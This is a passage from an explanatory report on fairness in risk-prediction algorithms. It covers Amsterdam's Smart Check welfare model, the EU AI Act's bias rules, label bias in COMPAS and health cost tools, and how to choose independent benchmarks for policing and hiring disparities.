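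#### Choosing a definition of fairness

Lighthouse Reports compares the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under four definitions of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged (statistical parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged (false discovery rate, or 1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
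| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, while the other three measures were higher for non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

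The false positive share equals the share of applicants flagged times the false discovery rate. Flags were more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, but the model flagged them so much more often that a larger share of them faced a needless investigation.

Equalizing this measure would not have equalized the false positive rates. The figures imply that, according to the city's records, 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants were worth investigating. Among applicants who were not worth investigating, equal false positive shares would still have left non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged.

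#### Reweighting and the pilot

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities. It did the opposite among the remaining cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and a need for investigation, and nearly equalized the false positive shares. In the city's own tests, the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

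But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not examined. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the conflict between the definitions in calling it mathematically guaranteed, since a more accurate model could have narrowed several gaps at once. But reweighting gives a model no new information about applicants.

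In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed.

| | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The accounts differ on how the city made that comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center article, caseworkers reviewed the same applications alongside the model, while according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced them.

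Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. With so few applications, chance could account for some of it.

#### Why the city stopped

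Project staff wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias." The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The government's public register of algorithms now lists Smart Check as out of use.

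The outcome partly supports the critics who had wanted a different kind of reform. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A council member thought the money might have been better spent on staff to contact residents in person. Green wants governments to consider alternatives like these before they adjust a model.

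But after ending the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers select people for investigation. By the city's own analysis, they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to the old process was also a decision. Anyone judging the whole system has to count the caseworkers' errors as well as the algorithm's.

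### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, but they do not apply yet. High-risk systems include AI used in law enforcement, employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for these systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the European Commission now gives the date as December 2, 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2028.

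The parts of the Act that apply as of December 2026 include its bans on certain practices and its rules on AI literacy and general-purpose models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The delay does not suspend existing laws against discrimination.

Article 4a of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data, including synthetic data, would be good enough. An auditor needs to know people's ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups. But Article 4a does not specify a statistical measure of bias, so it does not settle whether a provider should aim for calibration, equal error rates or Amsterdam's false positive share.

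US law does not settle the choice between criteria either. It restricts explicit racial thresholds, and its disparate impact rules also cover neutral practices that fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. Disparate impact is often judged by comparing group proportions.

The profiling check that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires comes closer to a specific fairness criterion, since it amounts to statistical parity. It would have shown that Smart Check's original model flagged non-Dutch applicants much more often than Dutch ones, but not how many of those flags were wrong.

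## Whether recorded base rates are the true ones

Every fairness criterion except statistical parity depends on who actually had the outcome, but auditors usually have only the kind of records the tool's designers used, such as arrest records. If police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in another, the records have label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. A tool could then meet a fairness criterion when outcomes are measured by arrests but violate it when they are measured by actual offending.

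### Why a tool's own data cannot reveal label bias

If there are no false arrests, a group's recorded base rate is its true base rate multiplied by its detection rate, the share of reoffenders whom police arrest. Several combinations of true base rates and detection rates produce the recorded rates of 50% and 30% in the two-group example.

| | Group A: true rate × detection | Group B: true rate × detection |
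|---|---|---|
| Police catch every reoffender | 50% × 1 = 50% | 30% × 1 = 30% |
| Both groups reoffend equally often | 60% × 5/6 = 50% | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| Group B reoffends more often | 50% × 1 = 50% | 75% × 2/5 = 30% |

Each group gives one equation with two unknowns, the rate of offending and the rate of detection. More records of the same kind would make the figures of 50% and 30% more precise, but would not separate the two unknowns. Improving a model trained on those records would only make it better at predicting arrests.

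The records rule out a uniform detection rate of 1/2 in group B, where 140 of the 200 flagged people had a new arrest. If police had caught exactly half of the reoffenders among those 200 people, there would have to be 280 reoffenders. If the overall detection rate in group B is 1/2, police must have caught at least 70% of flagged reoffenders and at most 40% of unflagged reoffenders. That could happen if police watch people with long records more closely.

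If the true reoffending rate is 60% in both groups, 100 reoffenders in group A and 300 in group B are missing from the records. The table is based on the assumption that, within each group, people with no new arrest are equally likely to be hidden reoffenders whether or not they were flagged. Group A's figure comes first in the table.

| Measure | If police catch every reoffender | If both true rates are 60% |
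|---|---|---|
| Share of people scored 0.7 who reoffend (PPV) | 70%, 70% | 76%, 83% |
| Share of people scored 0.2 who reoffend | 20%, 20% | 36%, 54% |
| Average score minus true base rate | 0, 0 | −0.1, −0.3 |
| FPR | 36%, 8.6% | 36%, 8.6% |
| FNR | 16%, 53% | 24%, 72% |
| Share flagged | 60%, 20% | 60%, 20% |

Calibration and base rate tracking go from passing to failing. Even weak calibration fails, however the hidden reoffenders are split between flagged and unflagged people, because at least 50% of unflagged people in group B reoffend, compared with at most 45% in group A. Predictive parity also fails in the table, but it could hold under a different split. If 60 of the hidden reoffenders in group A and 20 of those in group B were flagged, the PPV would be 80% in both groups.

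Error-rate balance and class balance fail whether or not the recorded base rates are the true ones. With true rates of 60%, the false positive rate is at least 20% in group A and at most 15% in group B, no matter which people reoffended without being recorded. Statistical parity also fails, by the same amount as before.

Label bias would therefore undermine the usual defense of this tool. A score of 0.7 would indicate less risk in group A than in group B, which defenders of calibration themselves consider unfair. Different base rates also could not explain the unequal error rates, because the true rates would be equal.

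### How much hidden reoffending would overturn the COMPAS findings

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, examined how much label bias would be enough to change the conclusions about COMPAS. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that the records were complete for Black defendants but missed some white reoffenders. If these unrecorded reoffenders made up 12% of white defendants, Black and white defendants would have the same true rate of reoffending.

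In that case, at least one of the gaps in error rates would widen, even though Northpointe had attributed the gaps to different base rates. COMPAS flagged 23% of white defendants who had no new arrest and 52% of those who did. If it flagged more than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, counting them correctly would lower the false positive rate for white defendants, which was already the lower of the two. If it flagged less than 52% of them, counting them correctly would raise the false negative rate for white defendants, which was already the higher one.

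The gaps in false positive and false negative rates both widen if COMPAS flagged between 23% and 52% of the hidden reoffenders. That seems likely if hidden reoffenders look riskier than people who did not reoffend but less risky than those whom police caught. If 12% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, ProPublica's counts imply that the actual false positive rate for white defendants was between 5% and 29%, depending on how many of the hidden reoffenders COMPAS flagged, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The false negative rate would be between 37% and 60%, compared with 28% for Black defendants. So even if both groups had reoffended at the same rate, their error rates would have differed at this threshold.

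The finding that COMPAS is calibrated by race is more fragile. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that COMPAS would fail a standard statistical test of calibration if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being recorded. ProPublica's data include 2,454 white defendants. If only a small proportion of the reoffenders at each score could be unrecorded, 30 would be enough.

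These are worst cases, because they assume the hidden reoffenders have the scores that would most hurt COMPAS's result. Failing the test means only that the difference between the groups is too large to attribute to chance, and such a difference can still be small. COMPAS could fail a different test if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, and would probably fail it at about 7%, whatever those defendants' scores.

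Label bias can also make a fair tool look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data that seemed to overstate white offenders' risk of rearrest. If police had missed 6.9% of white reoffenders, and those people's scores were distributed in a way that explained the gap, the tool would be calibrated for reoffending. Lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest records would then make the tool understate their risk of reoffending.

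### Arrests for violent crime

Some researchers try to avoid label bias by evaluating tools only on arrests for violence. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, describe three reasons for trusting these arrests more. The racial makeup of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of the people police arrest. Earlier studies of violent crimes known to police found that officers arrested Black offenders less often than white ones. Officers also have less discretion over arrests for violence than over arrests for minor offenses.

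The study examined these arrests using police reports of about 3.5 million violent crimes in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. Every crime had one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. The last column of the table shows a white offender's odds of arrest divided by a Black offender's, after adjusting for the circumstances of the crime, the people involved, the police agency and the state.

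| Offense | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 0.82 |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 1.04 |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 1.27 |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 1.03 |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 1.04 |

The ratios for murder and rape do not differ significantly from 1. The ratios for assault do differ significantly, but they are so close to 1 that the difference hardly matters.

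Location explains much of the gap in the unadjusted rates. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in the Nashville area. Each city's police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so the statewide arrest rate was much lower for Black offenders.

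Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Differences in how agencies record crimes could also contribute. The adjusted ratios changed with the mix of crimes, so they do not reliably measure how race affects arrest. White offenders seemed less likely than Black offenders to be arrested for rapes and simple assaults with Black victims.

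If these patterns also hold for people with risk scores, records of violent rearrests miss a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Correcting for this would increase the difference in recorded base rates. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova considered the opposite bias for COMPAS.

The police reports have large gaps, however. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, according to a national survey. Some agencies may leave out crimes that did not lead to an arrest, and some arrests are wrongful. The data also count most Hispanic people as white.

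An arrest rate per crime also differs from a detection rate per person. Tools usually predict whether someone will have any new arrest within a set period, so people who offend often are more likely to appear in the records. If each robbery has a 19% chance of leading to arrest, independently of the others, someone who commits five has a 65% chance of at least one arrest. At 36% per robbery, the chance is 89%. To correct the base rates, researchers would need to know how often each person offends, and police reports do not show which crimes the same person committed.

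### Estimating offenses from surveys

The strongest evidence that police arrest Black offenders at higher rates than white offenders comes from drug offenses. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses. Drug offenses seldom have a victim who calls the police, so arrests depend heavily on where officers patrol and whom they search.

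In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated how unequal arrest rates affect risk scores. Using criminal records from Harris County, Texas, they calculated the scores that four tools would give to 10,000 people. They then compared Black and white people in four steps.

1. They matched people of the same sex, similar age and similar arrest history, and measured the average difference in scores.
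2. They estimated what share of offenses lead to arrest, by race, sex and age. For drug offenses and drunk driving, they used the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which asks people about their own behavior. For violent and property crimes, they used the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks people about crimes they have suffered.
3. They divided the number of arrests by that share to estimate the number of offenses. For example, if 5% of offenses lead to arrest, 20 arrests imply 400 offenses.
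4. They randomly assigned some of the offenses that had not led to arrest to people in the Harris County records, usually giving more to people with more arrests for the same offense. They then matched people again on this estimated criminal history.

The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were, as a percentage of each tool's range.

| Tool | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offenses |
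|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8% | 10.7% |

The gap widens because the tools use arrest history as an input, and Black and white people with the same estimated number of offenses tend to have different numbers of arrests. On the Public Safety Assessment's 1-to-6 scale for any new arrest, the larger gap is about a third of a point.

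The gap for Black people remained when Zilka and colleagues varied their assumptions about who had committed the undetected offenses. The gap was smaller for the violence score than for the score for any arrest, which they think is probably because arrest rates for drugs and drunk driving are unequal. Their results are therefore compatible with the lower arrest rates for Black offenders in reports of violent crime.

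If the surveys are right about arrest rates, the study shows that past arrests are a biased measure of past offending. It does not show how much the tools overstate anyone's future offending, because the surveys do not track what people did after they were scored.

#### Errors in the surveys

Surveys have their own label bias. People may conceal or exaggerate drug use, and if one group conceals more, the survey will show a difference that does not exist. Suppose 20% of each group uses drugs, but 90% of users in one group admit it and only 60% in the other. The survey would record rates of 18% and 12%.

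The surveys' accuracy also depends on who answers. Zilka and colleagues warn that the surveys leave out people who are in prison or destitute. Other people refuse to take part, and if frequent offenders are more likely to refuse, the surveys will underestimate offending, especially in the group where more people offend often.

The victimization survey has different gaps. It cannot count drug possession or murder, because neither leaves a victim to interview. It relies on victims' impressions of an offender's race, and a burglary victim may never have seen the burglar. Zilka and colleagues left out property crimes where the victim could not describe the offender. They also had too few Hispanic cases to estimate separate arrest rates for violent and property crimes, so they used the rates for white people. This may explain why they found no clear increase in the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic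 white people.

Even an accurate survey showing equal drug use in the general population does not establish that Black and white defendants reoffend equally often. National arrest rates may also be wrong for one Texas county. In one version of the analysis, Zilka and colleagues estimated repeat offending for violent and property crimes from repeat arrests, which brings back the bias they wanted to remove.

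Despite these flaws, the surveys come closest to an independent benchmark for crime, one that neither the tool nor the police produced. Their errors have different causes from those in arrest records, so it is informative when victims' reports and arrests agree on the racial makeup of violent offenders. For drugs, misreporting alone could explain the mismatch between surveys and arrests only if Black users were about half as likely as white users to admit drug use, which is possible but would be a very large difference.

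### Whether biased records exaggerate the cost of fairness

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that equalizing false positive rates or detention rates in Broward County would increase violent crime by released defendants by 7% to 9%. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) that such estimates measure accuracy against biased arrests. If police miss more white reoffenders than Black ones, a tool that flags fewer Black people could become worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime.

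The reasoning is sound, but whether a court can flag both groups equally without catching fewer reoffenders depends on how large the label bias is. Suppose the court in the two-group example has to flag 400 people in each group, instead of 600 in group A and 200 in group B. It would replace 200 people from group A who have a score of 0.7 with 200 people from group B who have a score of 0.2. According to the records, it would catch 100 fewer reoffenders. If both groups really reoffend at a rate of 60%, it would catch between 25 and 73 fewer, depending on who the unrecorded reoffenders are.

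The recorded rates make the loss look larger than it is here, but some loss remains even though the true base rates are equal. It would disappear only if unflagged people in group B reoffended at least as often as flagged people in group A. The true rate among those unflagged people would have to be at least 70%, while their recorded rate is 20%.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also experimented with the COMPAS data, comparing a standard model with one adjusted to flag nearly equal shares of Black people and of everyone else. They checked both models against records of reoffending. They use "positive" to mean low risk, so the table converts their counts to the terms used for the other tools.

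| | Standard model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Black people flagged | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 |
| Other people flagged | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |
| Recorded reoffenders flagged | 210 of 441 | 20 of 441 |
| People with no recorded reoffense flagged | 90 of 803 | 3 of 803 |

The adjusted model achieved near-equality by flagging almost nobody. This greatly reduced the number of people wrongly flagged, but a court could do the same without an algorithm by releasing nearly everyone. An attempt to equalize error rates instead also reduced the number of people flagged, from 431 to 219. The experiment therefore cannot separate the drawbacks of equal treatment from those of a more lenient threshold.

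The adjusted model stopped flagging 190 people whom the records count as reoffenders. Even if the labels are biased because crimes by white people go undetected, failing to flag these 190 is still a drawback unless the records are wrong about them or their offenses were too minor to justify detention.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make the second argument. They point out that courts mainly want to prevent violence, whereas COMPAS predicts new offenses of any kind, including drug possession. This is a strong reason to predict a different outcome, but it does not undermine the Broward County estimates, which already used arrests for violent crime. If police arrest Black offenders less often for violence, correcting the label bias could increase the estimated loss.

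Their paper also reports that a common type of model amplifies the racial bias in its training data. Black people were 48% as likely as others to have a low-risk label in the data, but only 38% as likely in the model's predictions. However, the model learned to predict high and low COMPAS scores rather than arrests, so this result cannot show what happens when a model learns from biased arrest records.

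### Health costs and illness

In health care, researchers have compared a biased label with a better measure for the same people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that helps choose patients for extra care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the study's data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at an academic hospital. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

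The tool predicted the cost of a patient's care and used that cost as a measure of need. It predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual ones would have had little reason to object.

But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose it spends $3,000 for each chronic condition a white patient has and $2,000 for each one a Black patient has. A prediction of $6,000 could then be right for both a white patient with two conditions and a Black patient with three. A program that selects patients by predicted cost would treat these two patients as equally needy.

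Obermeyer and colleagues could see this because they also had data on the patients' illnesses. At the same level of illness, the tool was less likely to select Black patients for extra care. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites these figures.

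Illness is a much better measure of need than spending, but not a fully independent one, because the same health system diagnoses patients and pays for their care. People who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed conditions. If such conditions are more common among Black patients, the comparison understates the bias. Crime has no comparable second measure, because no dataset shows which crimes the defendants who received COMPAS scores committed without being caught.

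### When more information makes predictions worse

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommended estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that using every available fact can make those estimates less accurate when the label is biased. It gives the example of two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person probably committed fewer offenses than the other. If the neighborhood itself has little effect on behavior, that person is less likely to reoffend but may still be more likely to be arrested again.

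The table gives invented figures for people of the same age with the same number of past arrests, half of them in each neighborhood.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| True reoffending rate | 40% | 50% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 40% |
| Rearrest rate | 36% | 20% |
| Score if the model uses neighborhood | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Score if it does not | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Using neighborhood improves the prediction of arrests but ranks the two neighborhoods the wrong way round for offending. To see the general rule, let D be the amount by which an extra fact changes a person's score. Among people who are alike in every other fact the model uses, D averages zero. The effect on the model's error in predicting the true outcome is then

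**change in mean squared error = average of D² − 2 × covariance of D with the true outcome**

with the covariance taken among people who are otherwise alike. The first term always increases the error. In the table, D is 0.08 in one neighborhood and −0.08 in the other, so the average of D² is 0.0064. The covariance is −0.004, because the higher score goes to people who reoffend less often. Using neighborhood therefore increases the error by 0.0144.

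Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that adding a fact cannot improve the predictions if this covariance is zero or negative. A slightly positive covariance is not enough either, because the benefit must outweigh the first term in the formula. If the errors in the label are random and unrelated to any of the facts, extra information helps as usual.

Researchers used data on 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county to test how adding location affects predictions of offending. Because they did not know who had actually reoffended, they simulated reoffending under different assumptions. Adding location made the predictions worse when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offended less than otherwise similar people elsewhere, and better when they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more. They could not determine from the arrest data which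 assumption was right.

The health care data included the outcome, so it did not have to be simulated. Two models were trained to predict costs from a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, one using all 150 available variables and the other using only the 128 that described patients' current health. The smaller model, which left out past spending and demographic details, identified more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients, regardless of how many places the program had.

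## What a group's share of those flagged should be compared with

In the two-group example, 600 of the 800 people the tool flags belong to group A, a share of 75%. How over-represented this makes group A depends on the comparison. Group A makes up 50% of the people scored and 62.5% of the recorded reoffenders (500 of 800). Its share of the people who actually reoffend is unknown. The records are compatible with a share of 62.5% if police catch every reoffender, 50% if the groups reoffend equally often, and 40% if the true rates are 50% in group A and 75% in group B. Group A's share of those flagged is higher than all of these figures, by 12.5 to 35 percentage points.

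### Three claims about representation

People who object to a group's share of those flagged may mean that all groups' shares should be equal, that groups should be flagged at equal rates, or that each group's share should match its share of the people who actually have the predicted outcome. These claims need different evidence.

A rule that half the seats on a council must go to women requires equal shares. People can apply it without measuring a population, but its supporters need a moral argument for equal numbers. That argument would be hard to make for a flag that leads to jail. If group B had 3,000 members instead of 1,000, flagging 400 people from each group would flag 40% of group A but 13% of group B.

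Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, and checking them takes only a count of the pool from which the tool selects. A court knows how many people it scored in each group. But this check ignores how people entered the pool. In the earlier example where police arrested 2,000 more low-risk people from group A, the selection rates became equal although the tool still flagged the same 600 people in that group.

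Anyone who claims that flags should mirror reality has to choose a reference population, such as all residents or everyone who reoffends, and measure the group's share of it. If the benchmark comes from the same arrest records used to build the tool, the comparison shows only how closely the tool reproduces those records. The claim also needs a justification, because when a calibrated score is used with a single threshold, a group's share of those flagged often won't match even a perfect benchmark. This happens in the two-group example if the records are complete.

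### What makes a benchmark independent

A benchmark is independent if it comes from neither the system being tested nor the institutions that supply that system's data. For example, *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) uses location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida to measure how fast they drove. The data captured speed whether or not an officer was watching, so biased enforcement could not distort the measurements. Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding citation than white drivers traveling at the same speed. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) reports no discernible difference in speeding behavior between the groups. Rideshare drivers may not be typical, however, so the result is less certain for other motorists.

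Researchers have also found simpler ways to estimate who is on the road. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) lists several, including counts of drivers who were not at fault in two-vehicle crashes. Other methods compare police stops with stops based on radar and cameras, or look at stops after dark, when officers cannot easily see a driver's race.

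An independent benchmark can still be a poor fit if it covers a different place or period from the decisions under test. A city's residents, for example, are not the same people as the drivers on one of its roads. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) therefore used phone locations to estimate the racial makeup of drivers on particular roads in Chicago. Speed-camera tickets matched that makeup better than police stops did.

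The benchmark and the decisions should also use the same group categories. In the Chicago study, the race of stopped drivers came from police reports. For camera tickets, the researchers inferred race from the neighborhood where the ticket was mailed, according to UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. This mismatch could explain part of the difference between cameras and police. *Crisis Control through Administrative Records* compared officers' records of 735,166 Florida traffic stops with the race drivers gave when registering to vote. The two sources mostly agreed for Black and white drivers but differed more often for drivers who identified as Asian or Hispanic.

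Changing who counts as a member of a group can alter a result considerably. Schwartz, Rocha Beardall and Jahn (2026), in *Heightened risk of fatal police violence in and around reservations*, compared the rates at which police killed Native Americans on reservations and more than 10 miles away from them. The rate on reservations was 1.95 times as high when the population included only people who identified solely as Native American, and 3.55 times as high when it also included multiracial Native Americans. Including multiracial people more than doubled the population far from reservations but increased the population on reservations by only 20%.

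A benchmark with errors can still be useful if researchers know roughly how large the errors are. Schwartz and colleagues calculated that misclassification could fully explain the higher rates on and near reservations only if records listed another race for 60% to 78% of Native Americans who died far from reservations. Earlier studies had found that records misstated the race of 11% to 35% of Native Americans who died. The exact ratio between the rates is therefore uncertain, but misclassification is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

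### Residents, stops or arrests

Researchers who study police shootings disagree about whether to compare the people shot with all residents, people police stop, or people police arrest. In *On the challenges associated with the study of police use of deadly force*, Nix (2020) criticized a study by Schwartz and Jahn for using all residents. Only about 21% of US residents aged 16 or older had any contact with police in 2015. Nix argued that the others were at almost no risk of being shot, so estimating the risk requires knowing who encounters police.

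Schwartz and Jahn had defended their choice by saying that arrest counts are "themselves shaped by racial bias and segregation." Nix agreed that arrests were a flawed benchmark and conceded that stops could also bias the results, but still thought population rates did little to explain officers' decisions. A year later, Nix and Shjarback (2021), in *Factors associated with police shooting mortality*, used residents as their benchmark, partly because other data were not consistently available and partly because they considered police contacts and arrests "contaminated by police discretion."

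These invented figures show how that discretion can hide bias. Officers have 1,000 encounters with civilians in each group, 100 serious and 900 minor. They stop everyone in the serious encounters, but in the minor ones they stop 300 minority civilians and no white civilians. They use force against 30% of the minority civilians and 20% of the white civilians stopped in serious encounters, and against 2% of the civilians stopped in minor ones.

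| | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops | 400 | 100 |
| Uses of force | 30 + 6 = 36 | 20 |
| Force per stop | 9% | 20% |
| Force per encounter | 3.6% | 2% |

Someone who had only the stop records would conclude that officers used force more readily against white civilians, because the unjustified minor stops, most of which end without force, lower the share of minority stops that end in force. An analyst could correct this if the records showed which stops were serious. But *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that such controls often cannot remove the bias, because analysts don't see the people whom officers observed and let go.

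Knox and colleagues reanalyzed stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013. If officers did not discriminate in choosing whom to stop, an estimated 10% of uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory. Allowing for biased stops raised that estimate to 39%, and raised the estimated number of people handcuffed because of their race from 10,000 to about 56,000.

These corrections depend on an estimate of the share of stops of minority civilians that were discriminatory, which the article puts at 32% for Black civilians. Knox and colleagues' later *Corrigendum* concerns a table with separate results for Black and Hispanic civilians. The exact figures are therefore less certain than the general point that bias in who is stopped can hide bias in the use of force.

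Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) point out that estimating discrimination in the use of force also requires assuming that every encounter in a given patrol setting has the same chance of involving a minority civilian. This would be false if dangerous encounters involved one group more often than routine encounters did.

In *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) use differences in how intensively officers enforce the law to try to estimate the racial makeup of everyone at risk of entering police records. Their estimate starts from police data, so it is less independent than one based on phone locations, but it does not treat the people arrested as a fair sample.

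A population benchmark has the opposite weakness and can make a difference in exposure look like bias. Suppose two groups have 1,000 residents each, but 400 people from the first and 200 from the second drive past a patrol. If officers stop 10% of the passing drivers in each group, they will stop 40 people from the first and 20 from the second. The first group's stop rate per resident is twice as high, even though the officers treat everyone they see alike.

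That does not clear the police department, which may have chosen the patrol's location because of who lives nearby. Knox and colleagues caution that comparing encounters leaves out such decisions. A rate per resident is more useful for measuring the total burden on a group, while a rate per encounter is more useful for judging how officers behave. Nix and Shjarback call their population ratios descriptive and warn against treating them as evidence about officers' reactions.

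Counts of people shot can also mislead because many datasets include only deaths. In Nix and Shjarback's data, 45% of the people shot survived. In Florida, Black residents were about 3.1 times as likely as white residents to be fatally shot by police, but 5.3 times as likely to be shot and wounded. Counting only deaths would have understated the disparity, even with the same benchmark.

### The qualified labor pool

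The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar choice in an employment discrimination case, *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The federal government had accused a school district outside St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. The trial court saw nothing suspicious in the small number of Black teachers, because only about 2% of the pupils were Black. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison and held that the Black share of the district's teachers should be compared with the Black share of qualified teachers in the relevant labor market.

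In an earlier case about truck drivers, the Court had accepted a comparison with the general population because many people can drive a truck or learn to. But teaching requires qualifications that most people lack. The Court also noted that the law does not require a workforce to match the makeup of the population. But a large gap is evidence of discrimination, because fair hiring would ordinarily produce a roughly representative workforce over time.

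The Court still had to decide which area counted as the labor market. Of the 405 teachers Hazelwood hired over two school years, 15 (3.7%) were Black. The table shows how many Black teachers one would expect if Hazelwood had hired at random from each of two possible markets.

| Labor market | Black share of teachers in 1970 | Expected Black hires | Difference from 15, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
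| St. Louis County only | 5.7% | 23 | Less than 2 |
| County and city of St. Louis | 15.4% | 62 | More than 6 |

The Court considered a difference of more than two or three standard deviations hard to attribute to chance. By that test, the government's case was much stronger if the market included the city. Hazelwood objected that the city was trying to keep its teaching staff 50% Black, which would raise the benchmark and might also draw Black teachers away from the suburbs. The Court sent the case back to the trial court to determine, among other things, how much the city's policy had changed the racial makeup of its staff. The county figure was not fully independent either, because it included Hazelwood's own teachers, but they were too few to change it much.

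Justice Stevens pointed out in his dissent that a third of Hazelwood's new teachers lived in the city when the district hired them. That is a good reason to include the city in the comparison, because it shows where the district found its teachers.

Actual applicants could serve as the benchmark instead of either area. The Court said that data on them would be very relevant, and Justice White, in an opinion printed with *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), had reservations about the relative neglect of such data. But an employer influences who applies. In the 1960s Hazelwood recruited at mostly white colleges and made no serious effort at Missouri's two mostly Black four-year colleges. If that discouraged Black teachers from applying, a comparison with applicants would hide the effect.

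### Benchmark tests and outcome tests

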